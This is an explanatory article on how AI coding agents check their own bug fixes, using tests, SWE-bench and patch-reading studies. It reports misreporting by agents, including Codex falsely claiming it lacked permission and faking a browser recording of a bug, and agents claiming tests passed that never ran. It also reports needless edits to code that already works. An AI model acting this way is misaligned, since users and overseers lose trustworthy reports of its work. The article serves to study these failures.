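# How AI coding agents check their own fixes, and where the checks fail

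## What it means to check a fix

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it declares a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. When a user describes a bug, the agent searches the program for the cause and produces a patch, which is the set of edits it proposes as a fix. The agent can try to check whether the patch works before handing it over, and a user who has walked away from the session has little other evidence of whether it does.

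### The agent's loop

Simon Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines an agent as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent has a tool that executes code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex. A program surrounding the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. If it replies with a tool call, the surrounding program executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model replies with a message to the user. The full record of the run, with its messages, commands, outputs and edits, is called the trajectory.

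An agent fixing a bug tends to read the code, edit it, run it, and then report back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests. Claude runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, runs the tests again, and then reports back.

The basic mechanism doesn't force the agent to run anything between making the edit and reporting on it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users, Claude stops when the work looks done, and it has no other signal to go by unless it has a check it can run. Users can, for example, install a script that runs a check and blocks the agent from finishing until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row.

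When an agent writes "All tests pass" in its final message, the model generated that sentence, and it may not match what the computer printed when the test command ran earlier in the trajectory. Anthropic advises users to ask for the command and its output. Willison built a tool called Showboat for this purpose and describes it in *Agentic manual testing*. The tool runs a command and copies the real output into a document, which makes it harder for the agent to report a result that never happened.

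### A function with one bug

A function of one line is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose a website lists its articles page by page, and needs to know the number of the last page:

```python
def last_page(total, size):
    return total // size + 1
```

Here `total` is the number of articles and `size` is how many fit on a page. The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder. With 25 articles at ten to a page, `25 // 10` gives 2 full pages and the `+ 1` adds a page for the remaining five, so the function correctly returns 3. With 20 articles, none are left over, but the function still adds a page. It returns 3 instead of 2, so the site links to an empty third page. With no articles, the function correctly returns 1, because an empty list still shows one page.

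So the function fails only when the articles exactly fill the last page. With ten articles per page, that happens for one total in ten, and a developer who tries a few numbers at random could easily miss the bug.

Dividing and rounding up, with `math.ceil(total / size)`, counts a partly filled page as a page and corrects the wrong 3 to a 2. But it also gives an empty list zero pages, where the old code gave it one. This is a regression, which means the change breaks something that worked before. The full fix sets a minimum of one page with `max(1, math.ceil(total / size))`.

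| Call | Right answer | Original | Tempting fix | Full fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `last_page(20, 10)` | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |
| `last_page(25, 10)` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `last_page(0, 10)` | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

### Running, testing, reading

An agent that has just written the tempting fix can check it by running the program. In Python, it can use `python -c` to call `last_page(20, 10)` directly and look at the result. For a web service, it can send a request with the command-line tool curl, and for a page with buttons, it can drive a real browser and look at screenshots. Willison recommends all of these even for projects with plenty of tests, because every test can pass while the server crashes on startup or a crucial part of the page fails to appear. But a run only shows the behaviour for the inputs that were tried, so an agent that tries only 20 articles sees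 the expected 2 and has no reason to doubt the fix.

The agent can also run tests, which are small programs that try out the code automatically and can be rerun after every later change. Most of the problems in the cases below involve tests.

An agent can also judge a patch by reading it, without running anything. This is useful where the program is slow to run or hard to install. In principle it can do better than a run, since a careful reader of `math.ceil(total / size)` can reason about every total at once and notice the case where the total is zero. But the line looks like the standard way to count pages, and a reader who recognises it may not check any further. Anthropic suggests giving the job to a second copy of the model that sees only the edits and the criteria for judging them, which keeps the reasoning behind the patch from influencing the verdict. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer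 told to find gaps will usually report some, even when the work is sound.

### Tests and their oracles

To test a system is to do something to it and then observe its response, in the account that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give in their survey of the field. Something must then decide whether the response is acceptable. That part is the oracle. In everyday tests it is usually an assertion, a line that stops the test with a failure if a condition is false:

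```python
def test_exactly_full_pages():
    assert last_page(20, 10) == 2
```

The call `last_page(20, 10)` is the stimulus, the number it returns is the observation, and `== 2` is the oracle.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct behaviour, and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour. Replacing `== 2` with `> 0` would make the oracle unsound, because the buggy answer, 3, would pass. A test that checked the exact wording of an error message nobody had specified would be incomplete, because it would reject programs that work. Checking whether the program crashes is also an oracle, and it can be used on any run without extra work. It would catch `last_page(20, 0)`, which divides by zero, but not the actual bug, because the function returns 3 instead of 2 without crashing.

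The expected value in the assertion, 2, has to come from the bug report or from knowing what pages are for. It can't safely come from the program, because an agent that ran the original function, saw 3, and wrote `assert last_page(20, 10) == 3` would have a test that passes with the bug and fails once the bug is fixed.

The choice of input matters as much as the oracle. A test that asserts `last_page(25, 10) == 3` has an exact oracle and the right expected value, but it passes on both the original and the repaired code, so a pass doesn't show whether the bug is gone. An agent could change only a comment, then write and run this test and report a verified fix.

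A fail-to-pass test avoids this. It fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, as the test on 20 articles does. Programmers can check that they have such a test by running it before making the change and watching it fail, a habit called red/green test-driven development. Willison's *Red/green TDD* recommends this for coding agents in particular, because skipping that first run risks building a test that already passes and so confirms nothing about the new code.

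Even a good fail-to-pass test checks only for the bug it was written for. The test on 20 articles fails on the original code and passes on the full fix, but it also passes on the tempting fix, which breaks the empty list. A test on `last_page(0, 10)` catches that mistake. It passes on the original code, so it can't show that the reported bug is gone, but it is useful because it fails on a bad patch. The test on 25 articles is useful in the same way, though less so. It catches a patch that just deletes the `+ 1`, which gives the right answer for 20 articles and the wrong one for 25. A set of tests therefore needs to show both that the bug is gone and that the patch broke nothing else, and mostly different tests are needed for each.

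### Mocks and coverage

The number of articles probably comes from a database, which may not be available during a test. Programmers can replace it with a mock, an object that stands in for a real component during a test. For example, a test of the page footer might use a mock database that always reports 20 articles. This test can still expose the bug, because `last_page` still runs and returns its wrong answer. If the test instead replaces `last_page` with a mock that always returns 2, the footer looks correct, but the buggy function never runs. Both tests use a mock and report results in the same way, so one has to check what the mock replaced to tell whether the buggy function ran.

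Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. A lecture on testing at the New Jersey Institute of Technology defines statement coverage as the fraction of source statements that the tests execute. Coverage is popular partly because tools can compute it without human help. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google computed coverage daily for a billion lines of code. Low coverage is informative because testing can't rule out a bug in a line that no test runs.

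High coverage is much weaker evidence. The body of `last_page` is a single statement, so the test on 25 articles reaches 100 percent coverage of it while missing the bug. A test that calls `last_page(20, 10)` and asserts nothing would do the same. Kanat-Alexander writes in *Understanding Software* that running code without an assertion about its behaviour does not test it. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) defend coverage as a useful and objective number, but they also call it a "lossy and indirect metric" and want other techniques used with it. One such technique is to plant small faults in copies of the program, called mutants, and see whether the tests fail.

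### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept 2,294. In each of these, the developers had accepted a change that resolved an issue reported on the code-hosting site GitHub and came with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed before the change and passed after it. The developers' own patch is the reference fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that fix, but never sees the held-out tests that will grade its patch. The grader then takes a clean copy of the old code, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs everything in the test files that the developers had touched.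 The patch succeeds only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every test that passed both before and after the reference fix still does. A missing test counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 of the other kind, which are meant to catch regressions.

One of the tasks comes from SymPy, an algebra library, where a function called `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that text and checks that it returns the right expression. This example appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks selected after 93 software developers had screened the originals for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Many later studies use the subset, but OpenAI has since stopped using it because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding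 capabilities* (2026) explains. Whoever runs the benchmark also has to keep the agent from finding the answers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI gives the agent no network access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the reference fix.

Suppose the `last_page` bug were a SWE-bench task, and the developers had fixed it fully but added only the test on 20 articles. An agent that submits `math.ceil(total / size)` would pass that test. The grader would catch the regression only if someone happened to have already written a test for the empty list in the same test file.

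## Reproducing the bug: a faked video and repairs to working code

Before changing `last_page`, an agent can call `last_page(20, 10)` and see whether it returns 3. Programmers call this reproducing the bug. It confirms that the reported problem exists in the code, and it gives the agent a check to repeat after the edit. But an agent can skip this step, reproduce the bug somewhere other than in the real program, or report a check it never ran. A user who reads only the final message may not be able to tell any of these from good work.

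### The Codex video

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) describes asking Codex, around mid-2025, which commit (a recorded change to the code) had introduced a user interface bug. The usual tool for this is `git bisect`, which tries a commit in the middle of the suspect range, discards the half that can't contain the faulty commit, and repeats. It needs a way to tell a good version from a bad one. Luu's code had no tests and `git bisect` wouldn't work on it, so he gave Codex two dates and asked it to do the search itself.

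Codex immediately named a commit from after the later date, which couldn't be right. When Luu objected, it gave another obviously wrong answer once or twice, then a plausible one. Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory. Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed that this commit broke the feature.

Luu then asked for a video of the full application running in the normal browser test environment. Codex said it didn't have permission to make one, which Luu says was a lie. It offered instead to film the bug before and after the commit using Playwright, a tool that lets a script control a browser. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found the video convincing, but something felt off, so he went through the steps by hand on both versions and found that the reproduction was fake. Codex had filmed an artificial browser environment designed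 to show the bug.

This before-and-after comparison would have been good evidence if it had involved the real program. The same kind of comparison makes a fail-to-pass test useful. For `last_page`, an agent could write a small web page with its own copy of the function, record it with and without the bug, and show the footer changing from 2 to 3. Both recordings would show real output from running code, but the site's own `last_page` would never have run. A footer test that replaces `last_page` with a mock has the same weakness.

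Luu still uses videos. In his experience, making agents produce one reduces false bug reports somewhat, and having an agent review it reduces them further. It also helps to have agents review the video and the test code that produced it separately. That last check seems right for the Codex case, because the video was persuasive but the test code would have shown what the browser was loading.

### Bug reports for code that already works

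Luu's story is a single case, but *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures the simpler failure, where the agent never tries to reproduce the bug. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the developers' reference fix already applied. The agent receives the original bug report, although there is nothing left to repair. It succeeds if it leaves the executable code unchanged, though it can add tests, comments or documentation. This situation is common in real projects because people report the same bug twice or someone fixes it in a parallel change.

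In the main version of the experiment, the software was installed and ready to run, and the project's latest commit was the fix itself. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in its maker's own agent program. Given only the bug report, the agents made needless edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0 percent of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro did so least often, in 36.5 percent, according to *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code*, a summary written for Codex users.

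Making the answer easier to find helped only a little. When the project also contained a correct test for the bug, which the agent could run and watch pass, the two rates rose to 72.7 and 70.0 percent. Without the project history and the installed software, they fell to 50.0 and 52.5 percent. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason more made no significant difference.

Gloaguen and colleagues had another model label the commands and outputs in Sonnet 4.6's runs. Sonnet looked at the project history in 63.8 percent of the runs where it rightly left the code alone, compared with 31.4 percent of the runs that ended in a needless edit. It tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49.2 percent of the first group and 30.0 percent of the second. Both habits were more common in runs with the right outcome. The claim in the summary for Codex users that agents rarely check the history is overstated, since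 Sonnet 4.6 checked it in about half of its runs.

The claim fits other models better. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which wrote the paper, also ran the experiment on a different sample of 235 tasks, and no model did significantly better than 50 percent. The Claude models and GLM-5 usually began by trying to trigger the bug, while most others went straight to patching. On one task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.4 mini edited the code before running the relevant test, then submitted the unnecessary change anyway.

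Most of the needless edits were repairs to code unrelated to the reported issue. Sonnet changed such code in 87.1 percent of its failed runs. The SRI Lab describes a run in which GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the reported bug, then wrongly identified a new bug in an unrelated part of the program and committed a change for it without checking whether the change did anything.

### Telling the agent to reproduce first

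The natural remedy is to tell the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this instruction and two other additions to the bug report on two models. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
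| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Asking for a reproduction did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The harm may not be general, because in the SRI Lab's sample GPT-5.4 mini improved from 24 to 30 percent with the same kind of instruction. With the instruction, Sonnet reproduced before editing in 70.0 percent of runs, up from 42.5 percent, and acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent, up from 68.0 percent. But it left the code unchanged in only 65.5 percent. By these labels, in at least 14 percent of runs Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

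The prompt's wording explains some of this. After asking for a reproduction, it continues "Then fix the issue", with no instruction for when the bug doesn't appear, so an agent that takes it literally has to change something. The version that worked tells the agent in that case to report that the issue isn't present and make no changes. Under that prompt, Sonnet acknowledged the earlier fix in 81.0 percent of runs, about as often as before, but now it mostly stopped there without changing anything.

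Gloaguen and colleagues call the underlying problem an action bias and suspect that it comes from training, where nearly every task requires a patch. I think their experiments can only support claims about the effect of prompts, because the researchers varied the instructions but not the training.

Allowing the agents to stop helped far more than ordering them to look, which shows that missing information was only part of the problem.

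With the instruction that worked, both models fixed about as many real bugs on ordinary SWE-bench tasks as before, but they wrongly left half-fixed code alone more often. To test this, the researchers took 150 tasks and applied a wrong patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so that the agent still had work to do. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no changes in 70.7 percent of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With permission to make no changes, the figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent. Most of the harm occurred even without a special instruction, though. Sonnet resolved 27.3 percent of the same tasks when it started from the original buggy code, but 8.7 percent when it started from the bad patch.

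An agent could make the same mistake with `last_page` if someone had already applied the tempting fix. It would test the function with the 20 articles from the bug report, get the correct answer of 2, and leave the code unchanged, even though the function still fails on an empty list.

### Reports of checks that never ran

An agent that skips a check can still claim to have done it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement of false claims, compares agents' reports with records of what the agents did. It uses real conversations between developers and agents in public projects. Of 435 reports, 37.24 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

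Few of those claims may be invented test runs. Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated what the agent had done or when, and 21 misstated the result of a check. In 235, the agent overstated its success, sometimes after real edits and passing tests. The set includes only errors that users noticed, so it may miss convincing false claims about test runs.

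Some cases fall between a false report and a sloppy one. One agent ran a linter, a tool that scans code for errors, and filtered its output down to a line recording that it had checked 236 files. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Like the Codex video, that test ran in the wrong environment, but nothing suggests that the agent set it up to mislead.

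*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer to counting invented test runs. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and agent program on six small tasks, three times each, and compared their final messages with their command logs. One of his counts combines runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. Invented test runs alone can't have been more common than that in this small sample.

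Developers' own tests suggest that newer models make fewer false claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures misleading final messages in coding tasks, including false claims of completed actions or verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol produced them four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI picked tasks likely to provoke such messages and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task.

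Newer models may summarize their work much more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for those models, reports dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, which did comparatively well on FixedBench. But honest summaries don't guarantee careful checking. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same system card describes recurring failures in 886 sessions inside Anthropic, including skipping verification steps that take almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

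### Mistakes and deception

The trajectory alone shows when an agent skipped reproduction, because it contains no attempt to trigger the bug before the first edit. An agent can skip this step without making any false statement. Nothing in the FixedBench results suggests deception either, since the agents made their needless edits openly and changing their instructions prevented many of them.

A reproduction in the wrong environment is harder to spot because the trajectory contains a real command with real output. Someone has to check which code ran or repeat the steps in the real program, as Luu did. His case looks worse than the plugin test because Codex made a false statement about its permissions and then built an environment that displayed the difference it needed to show. Still, a model might build an illustration of its own theory and then wrongly present it as a recording of the application.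 Luu's manual check showed that the video was fake, but not why Codex made it.

Command logs can prove a report false, and an evaluation can automate the comparison, but neither can show whether the agent knew the report was false. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes an experiment with planted files that a program can load by accident in place of the intended module. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run, while independent logs recorded 19 executions. The agent may have known its report was false, or it may have missed executions that happened in the background of other commands.

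The model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether a mistake was honest or strategic, for instance if it contains a plan to fake a result. OpenAI makes this argument in the Astra system card, adding that the two can be hard to tell apart from actions alone. But the same card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Gloaguen and colleagues left the reasoning out when they had a model label Sonnet's runs, because they had found that it misled the labelling model.

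## Judging a patch by reading it

In execution-free judgement, an agent reads a patch instead of running it. The agent produces only an argument, with no output from running the code that anyone could inspect, and the argument may depend on a function the agent never opened.

Judging a patch by reading it is attractive because running code can take a lot of setup. Running a project's tests requires installing the right versions of the language and every library the project uses, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and interpret the results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even advanced automated pipelines succeed at this for only a limited share of projects, and that many private and older projects have no usable tests. The burden matters most in training, where a developer rewards a model for correct patches and needs a verdict on every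 attempt. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single training run can involve on the order of 100,000 patches.

### When two patches are equivalent

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), a study from Meta, tests whether an agent can read two patches for the same bug and tell if they do the same thing. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, so the study uses a narrower definition. Two patches are *equivalent modulo tests* if every test in the project's suite either passes under both or fails under both. The suite consists of the fail-to-pass tests and the existing tests that should keep passing.

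This lets the researchers establish the right answer easily, by running the tests and comparing the results. It also makes equivalence depend on what the tests cover. If the tests for `last_page` cover only 20 and 25 articles, the tempting fix and the full fix are equivalent, since both return 2 and 3 respectively. If someone adds a test for the empty list, the two fixes are no longer equivalent.

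One of the two patches can be the reference fix, which passes every test. Any equivalent patch must also pass every test, so checking whether the two are equivalent is a way to check whether the other patch is correct.

### Meta's procedure

The agent in these experiments can search and read the whole project and take up to 100 steps. It can't look at the project's history, and it can't run the project's code because Ugare and Chandra don't install the libraries the code needs. It can run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves in general.

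With the standard prompt, the agent explains its thinking however it likes and answers yes or no. The alternative, *semi-formal reasoning*, gives it a template to fill in:

1. State the definition of equivalence and which tests count.
2. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each fail-to-pass test, trace the code under one patch and claim a pass or a failure, with the reason. Do the same for the other patch and compare. Repeat this for any existing tests that the patches could affect differently.
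4. Work through the edge cases that the tests actually exercise.
5. Name a test that gives different results under the two patches, or argue that no such test exists.
6. Apply the definition and answer.

Their main example comes from Django, where dates before the year 1000 produced the wrong two-digit year. Two agents had proposed different repairs.

Patch 1 returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. For the year 476, this seems to pad the number to 0476 and keep the last two digits. Patch 2 uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`, which takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Both appear to give 76, and with the standard prompt the agent called the patches equivalent.

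The template required the agent to trace the call to `format`, so it searched for the definition. The file defines its own `format` function, which Python finds before the built-in one. That function expects a date, but Patch 1 calls it with the number 476, and the program crashes when it tries to read a day from that number. The relevant test therefore fails under Patch 1 and passes under Patch 2.

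On its first reading, the agent got the arithmetic right but was wrong about which function would run. Running the test once would have exposed the crash.

### How much the template helped

Ugare and Chandra first tried the template on 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for bugs in SWE-bench Verified. To make the set difficult, they included pairs that look alike even though one patch passes the tests and the other fails. When Claude Opus 4.5 read the patches, its accuracy rose from 78.2 percent with the standard prompt to 88.8 percent with the template, but the average number of steps it needed also rose, from 10 to 28.

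Most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0 to 93.0 percent, compared with a rise from 78.6 to 82.9 percent on pairs with different outcomes. These percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs, which would mean the template cut false alarms from 22 to 7 and missed differences from 15 to 12. The template therefore helped mostly by stopping the agent from claiming differences that the tests wouldn't show, and the Django example is not typical of the gain. This is useful, but missed differences, which fell only slightly, are the greater danger to someone deciding whether to accept a patch.

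The second experiment is closer to grading. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches written by an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and asked the reader to compare each with the reference fix. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model call, patches and bug report only | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One model call, with the changed files added | 82.0 | 87.5 |
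| Agent exploring the project, standard prompt | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent exploring the project, template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

A program that only measures how similar the two texts are reached 73 percent, even with a cut-off chosen to suit these same patches. Letting Opus explore the project did not help until it also had the template, presumably because without the template nothing prompted it to open the relevant files.

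The 93 percent figure is for a reader that saw both the reference fix and the fail-to-pass tests. Those are available to a developer training a model on old bugs, but not to an agent repairing a new one. Some of the bugs may also have been in the models' training data, which could inflate all the figures, although it shouldn't favour one prompt over the other.

When Ugare and Chandra examined the remaining errors, they found that the agent sometimes still assumed what a function did without tracing its code. If a library's source code wasn't available, the agent guessed what the function did from its name. In other cases, the agent noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

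A template can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a separate experiment with questions about code, the agent had to say whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. It traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be empty, and confidently answered yes. It had missed that later code already handled that case.

### Readers without the reference fix

He and colleagues tested readers under conditions closer to an agent's own, showing them the patch and the tests but not the reference fix. They used 128 patches, half of them bad, from SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of bugs. Most of the patches came from tasks where some agents had succeeded and others had failed.

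The researchers scored the readers mainly by F1 for rejecting bad patches. F1 is 1 if the reader rejects every bad patch and no good ones, and 0 if it rejects no bad patches. Without a template, the open model GLM-5 scored 0.256 and caught fewer than a third of the bad patches. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.032.

The paper's own method did better than Meta's template on every reported measure. The agent still fills in a form, but an ordinary program checks the entries and can reject the verdict. For example, the agent can't accept a patch if it has recorded that a test would fail, or if a required analysis doesn't cite a line of code. The program can check that the cited line exists, but not that the agent has understood it. The method raised GLM-5's score to 0.543 and Qwen's to 0.496.

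Frontier models also do poorly when they judge patches without special training. Zeng and colleagues measured how often a model scores a correct patch higher than a wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 75.9 percent on patches from SWE-bench Verified but only 59.5 percent on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. A much smaller model they trained for the task reached 81.0 and 72.1 percent. It had the reference fix to work from, and it sent helpers to search the project to answer specific questions before it judged a patch.

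A model that judges patches by reading them can still help choose among several. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one of three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, each written by a different model. Its choices solved 78.2 percent of the tasks. The three models averaged 76.1 percent, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4 percent, so Gemini gained about a quarter of what was possible. Critics, which are models that comment on a solution so that its author can revise it, bring similarly modest gains. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists three critics that raised a coding model's success rate on competition problems from 30.5 percent to between 32.1 and 33.4 percent.

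### Why readers miss bugs

To predict what a program will do, a reader has to track the value of every variable as the program changes it. This is easy for `last_page(20, 10)`, which involves one division, but much harder for a loop that updates a table hundreds of times, because one slip can make everything after it wrong. Agents attempt this tracing even when they could run the code. *CodeMind* (2024) identified 419 trajectories of one agent, SWE-agent, in which the written reasoning contained phrases such as "let me trace".

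*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the output of their own programs. CWM, an open model from Meta, was right 57.7 percent of the time on one set of competition problems and 68.6 percent on another. The researchers then trained its base version on step-by-step explanations of real program runs, and rewarded it for correct predictions as well as for solving problems. The resulting model was right 80.2 and 86.5 percent of the time. The programs were single files, far smaller than the projects in SWE-bench, and calculations such as multiplying large numbers remained difficult.

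Acting on poor predictions can make a model's results worse. Maimon and colleagues also had models predict how their solutions would do on a problem's example tests, then submit or revise the code accordingly. Models without the special training did worse this way, with Qwen3-32B's success rate falling from 44.7 to 34.1 percent on one set and from 58.6 to 38.5 percent on the other. The specially trained CWM benefited. It reached 63.2 percent on the first set, compared with 60.8 percent for a version trained only to solve problems. With real test results instead of predictions, it reached 65.3 percent.

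A reader can also misjudge code because they recognise what it is meant to do. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell correct programs from an equal number of wrong ones that were good enough to pass a weak check. GPT-3.5 and two open models were right about 60 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and tended to call the wrong programs correct. GPT-4 was right about 80 percent of the time and did not show that bias.

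In another test, the models had to predict a program's output without seeing the problem it was supposed to solve. When the program was wrong, they often predicted what a correct one would have printed. Apparently they had worked out the purpose from the code and answered as if the code achieved it. A reader could make the same mistake with the tempting fix for `last_page`, expecting it to return 1 for an empty list because a page counter should.

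Those models are long out of date, and Maimon and colleagues show that training can greatly improve predictions. But GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B scored low on bad patches, which suggests that newer models still tend to accept plausible code.

Gu and colleagues found no sign that models were worse at spotting their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. If that still holds, using a different model to review a patch won't help merely because it is different. But their models judged each program afresh, while an agent reviewing its own patch may still have the reasoning that led to the mistake in its context. Agents that audited their own code for the Zstd compression format often repeated the error they had made when writing it.

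Methods that judge a patch without running it can also be influenced by things that don't affect the code's behaviour. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that these methods are sometimes sensitive to a patch's style.

### The case for reading

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 competition problems, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote a correct program for 63.0 percent of the problems and verified correctly for 87.0 percent. On the hardest 34 problems, the figures were 32.4 and 76.5 percent.

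This supports reading less than it first appears to, because the model in *PGS* writes checks that a computer then runs, so the system doesn't rely on the model's opinion of the code. The checks test general properties of a correct answer, such as that a sorted list never decreases. For `last_page`, one property is that the result is never below 1, which the tempting fix would violate on the empty list. The result shows that a model can often describe a correct answer when it can't write the program, but checks based on that description still have to be run on the code.

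The more direct evidence comes from forbidding agents to run code. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this on 200 SWE-bench tasks by telling agents not to run tests or project scripts and leaving the projects' libraries uninstalled. Across Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the share of bugs fixed was only 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited execution. Claude Code used 56 to 62 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and finished in about half the time, while Codex saved much less.

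The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but with 100 tasks per comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from execution. When the researchers blocked Claude Code's test commands instead of relying on the prompt, it fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run anything. Zeng and colleagues report losses of 3.0 to 13.9 points when they removed the installed environment from several frontier models.

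Lin and colleagues also looked at the tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. In the cases where Claude Code ran its own checks on these tasks, at least one check passed 81 percent of the time. For Codex, the figure was 100 percent. All of these patches later failed the official tests. So an agent may lose little by not running code partly because it chooses weak checks. For example, an agent that tests `last_page` only with 25 articles would lose nothing by skipping the test.

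When the compiler engineer Em Chu asks a model to audit code, Chu tells it to read and understand the code itself, without delegating to other agents or running anything. Chu finds the model "significantly dumber" when it may do either, and says that by default it doesn't really read or reason about code. Chu hasn't measured the effect, but one possible explanation is that a model that can run the program may take a successful run as its answer and stop reading.

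Lin and colleagues report one result that points the same way. On the 13 tasks where the reference fix changed four or more separate places, Claude Code fixed six bugs without running code and three when running it. They suggest that test output may crowd out the reasoning such repairs need. Thirteen tasks are too few to settle this, and Codex did equally well with and without execution.

None of this justifies accepting a patch without running it when running it is easy. Chu's method suits an audit, where the aim is to find problems nobody has thought to test. If the reader suspects that an empty list breaks `last_page`, someone can call `last_page(0, 10)` to check.

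### How many accepted patches are wrong

How far to trust a reader's approval also depends on what share of the patches were correct to begin with. Ugare and Chandra give only the overall accuracy for their 200 patches, so suppose a reader is right about 93 percent of correct patches and 93 percent of wrong ones.

If 80 of every 100 patches are right, the reader accepts 0.93 × 80 = 74.4 of them on average. It also accepts 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 of the wrong ones. That makes 75.8 accepted patches, of which about 2 percent are wrong. If only 30 of 100 are right, the reader accepts 27.9 right patches and 4.9 wrong ones, and about 15 percent of the accepted patches are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of patches that are right and *a* is the reader's accuracy:

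wrong share of accepted patches = (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) / [*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)]

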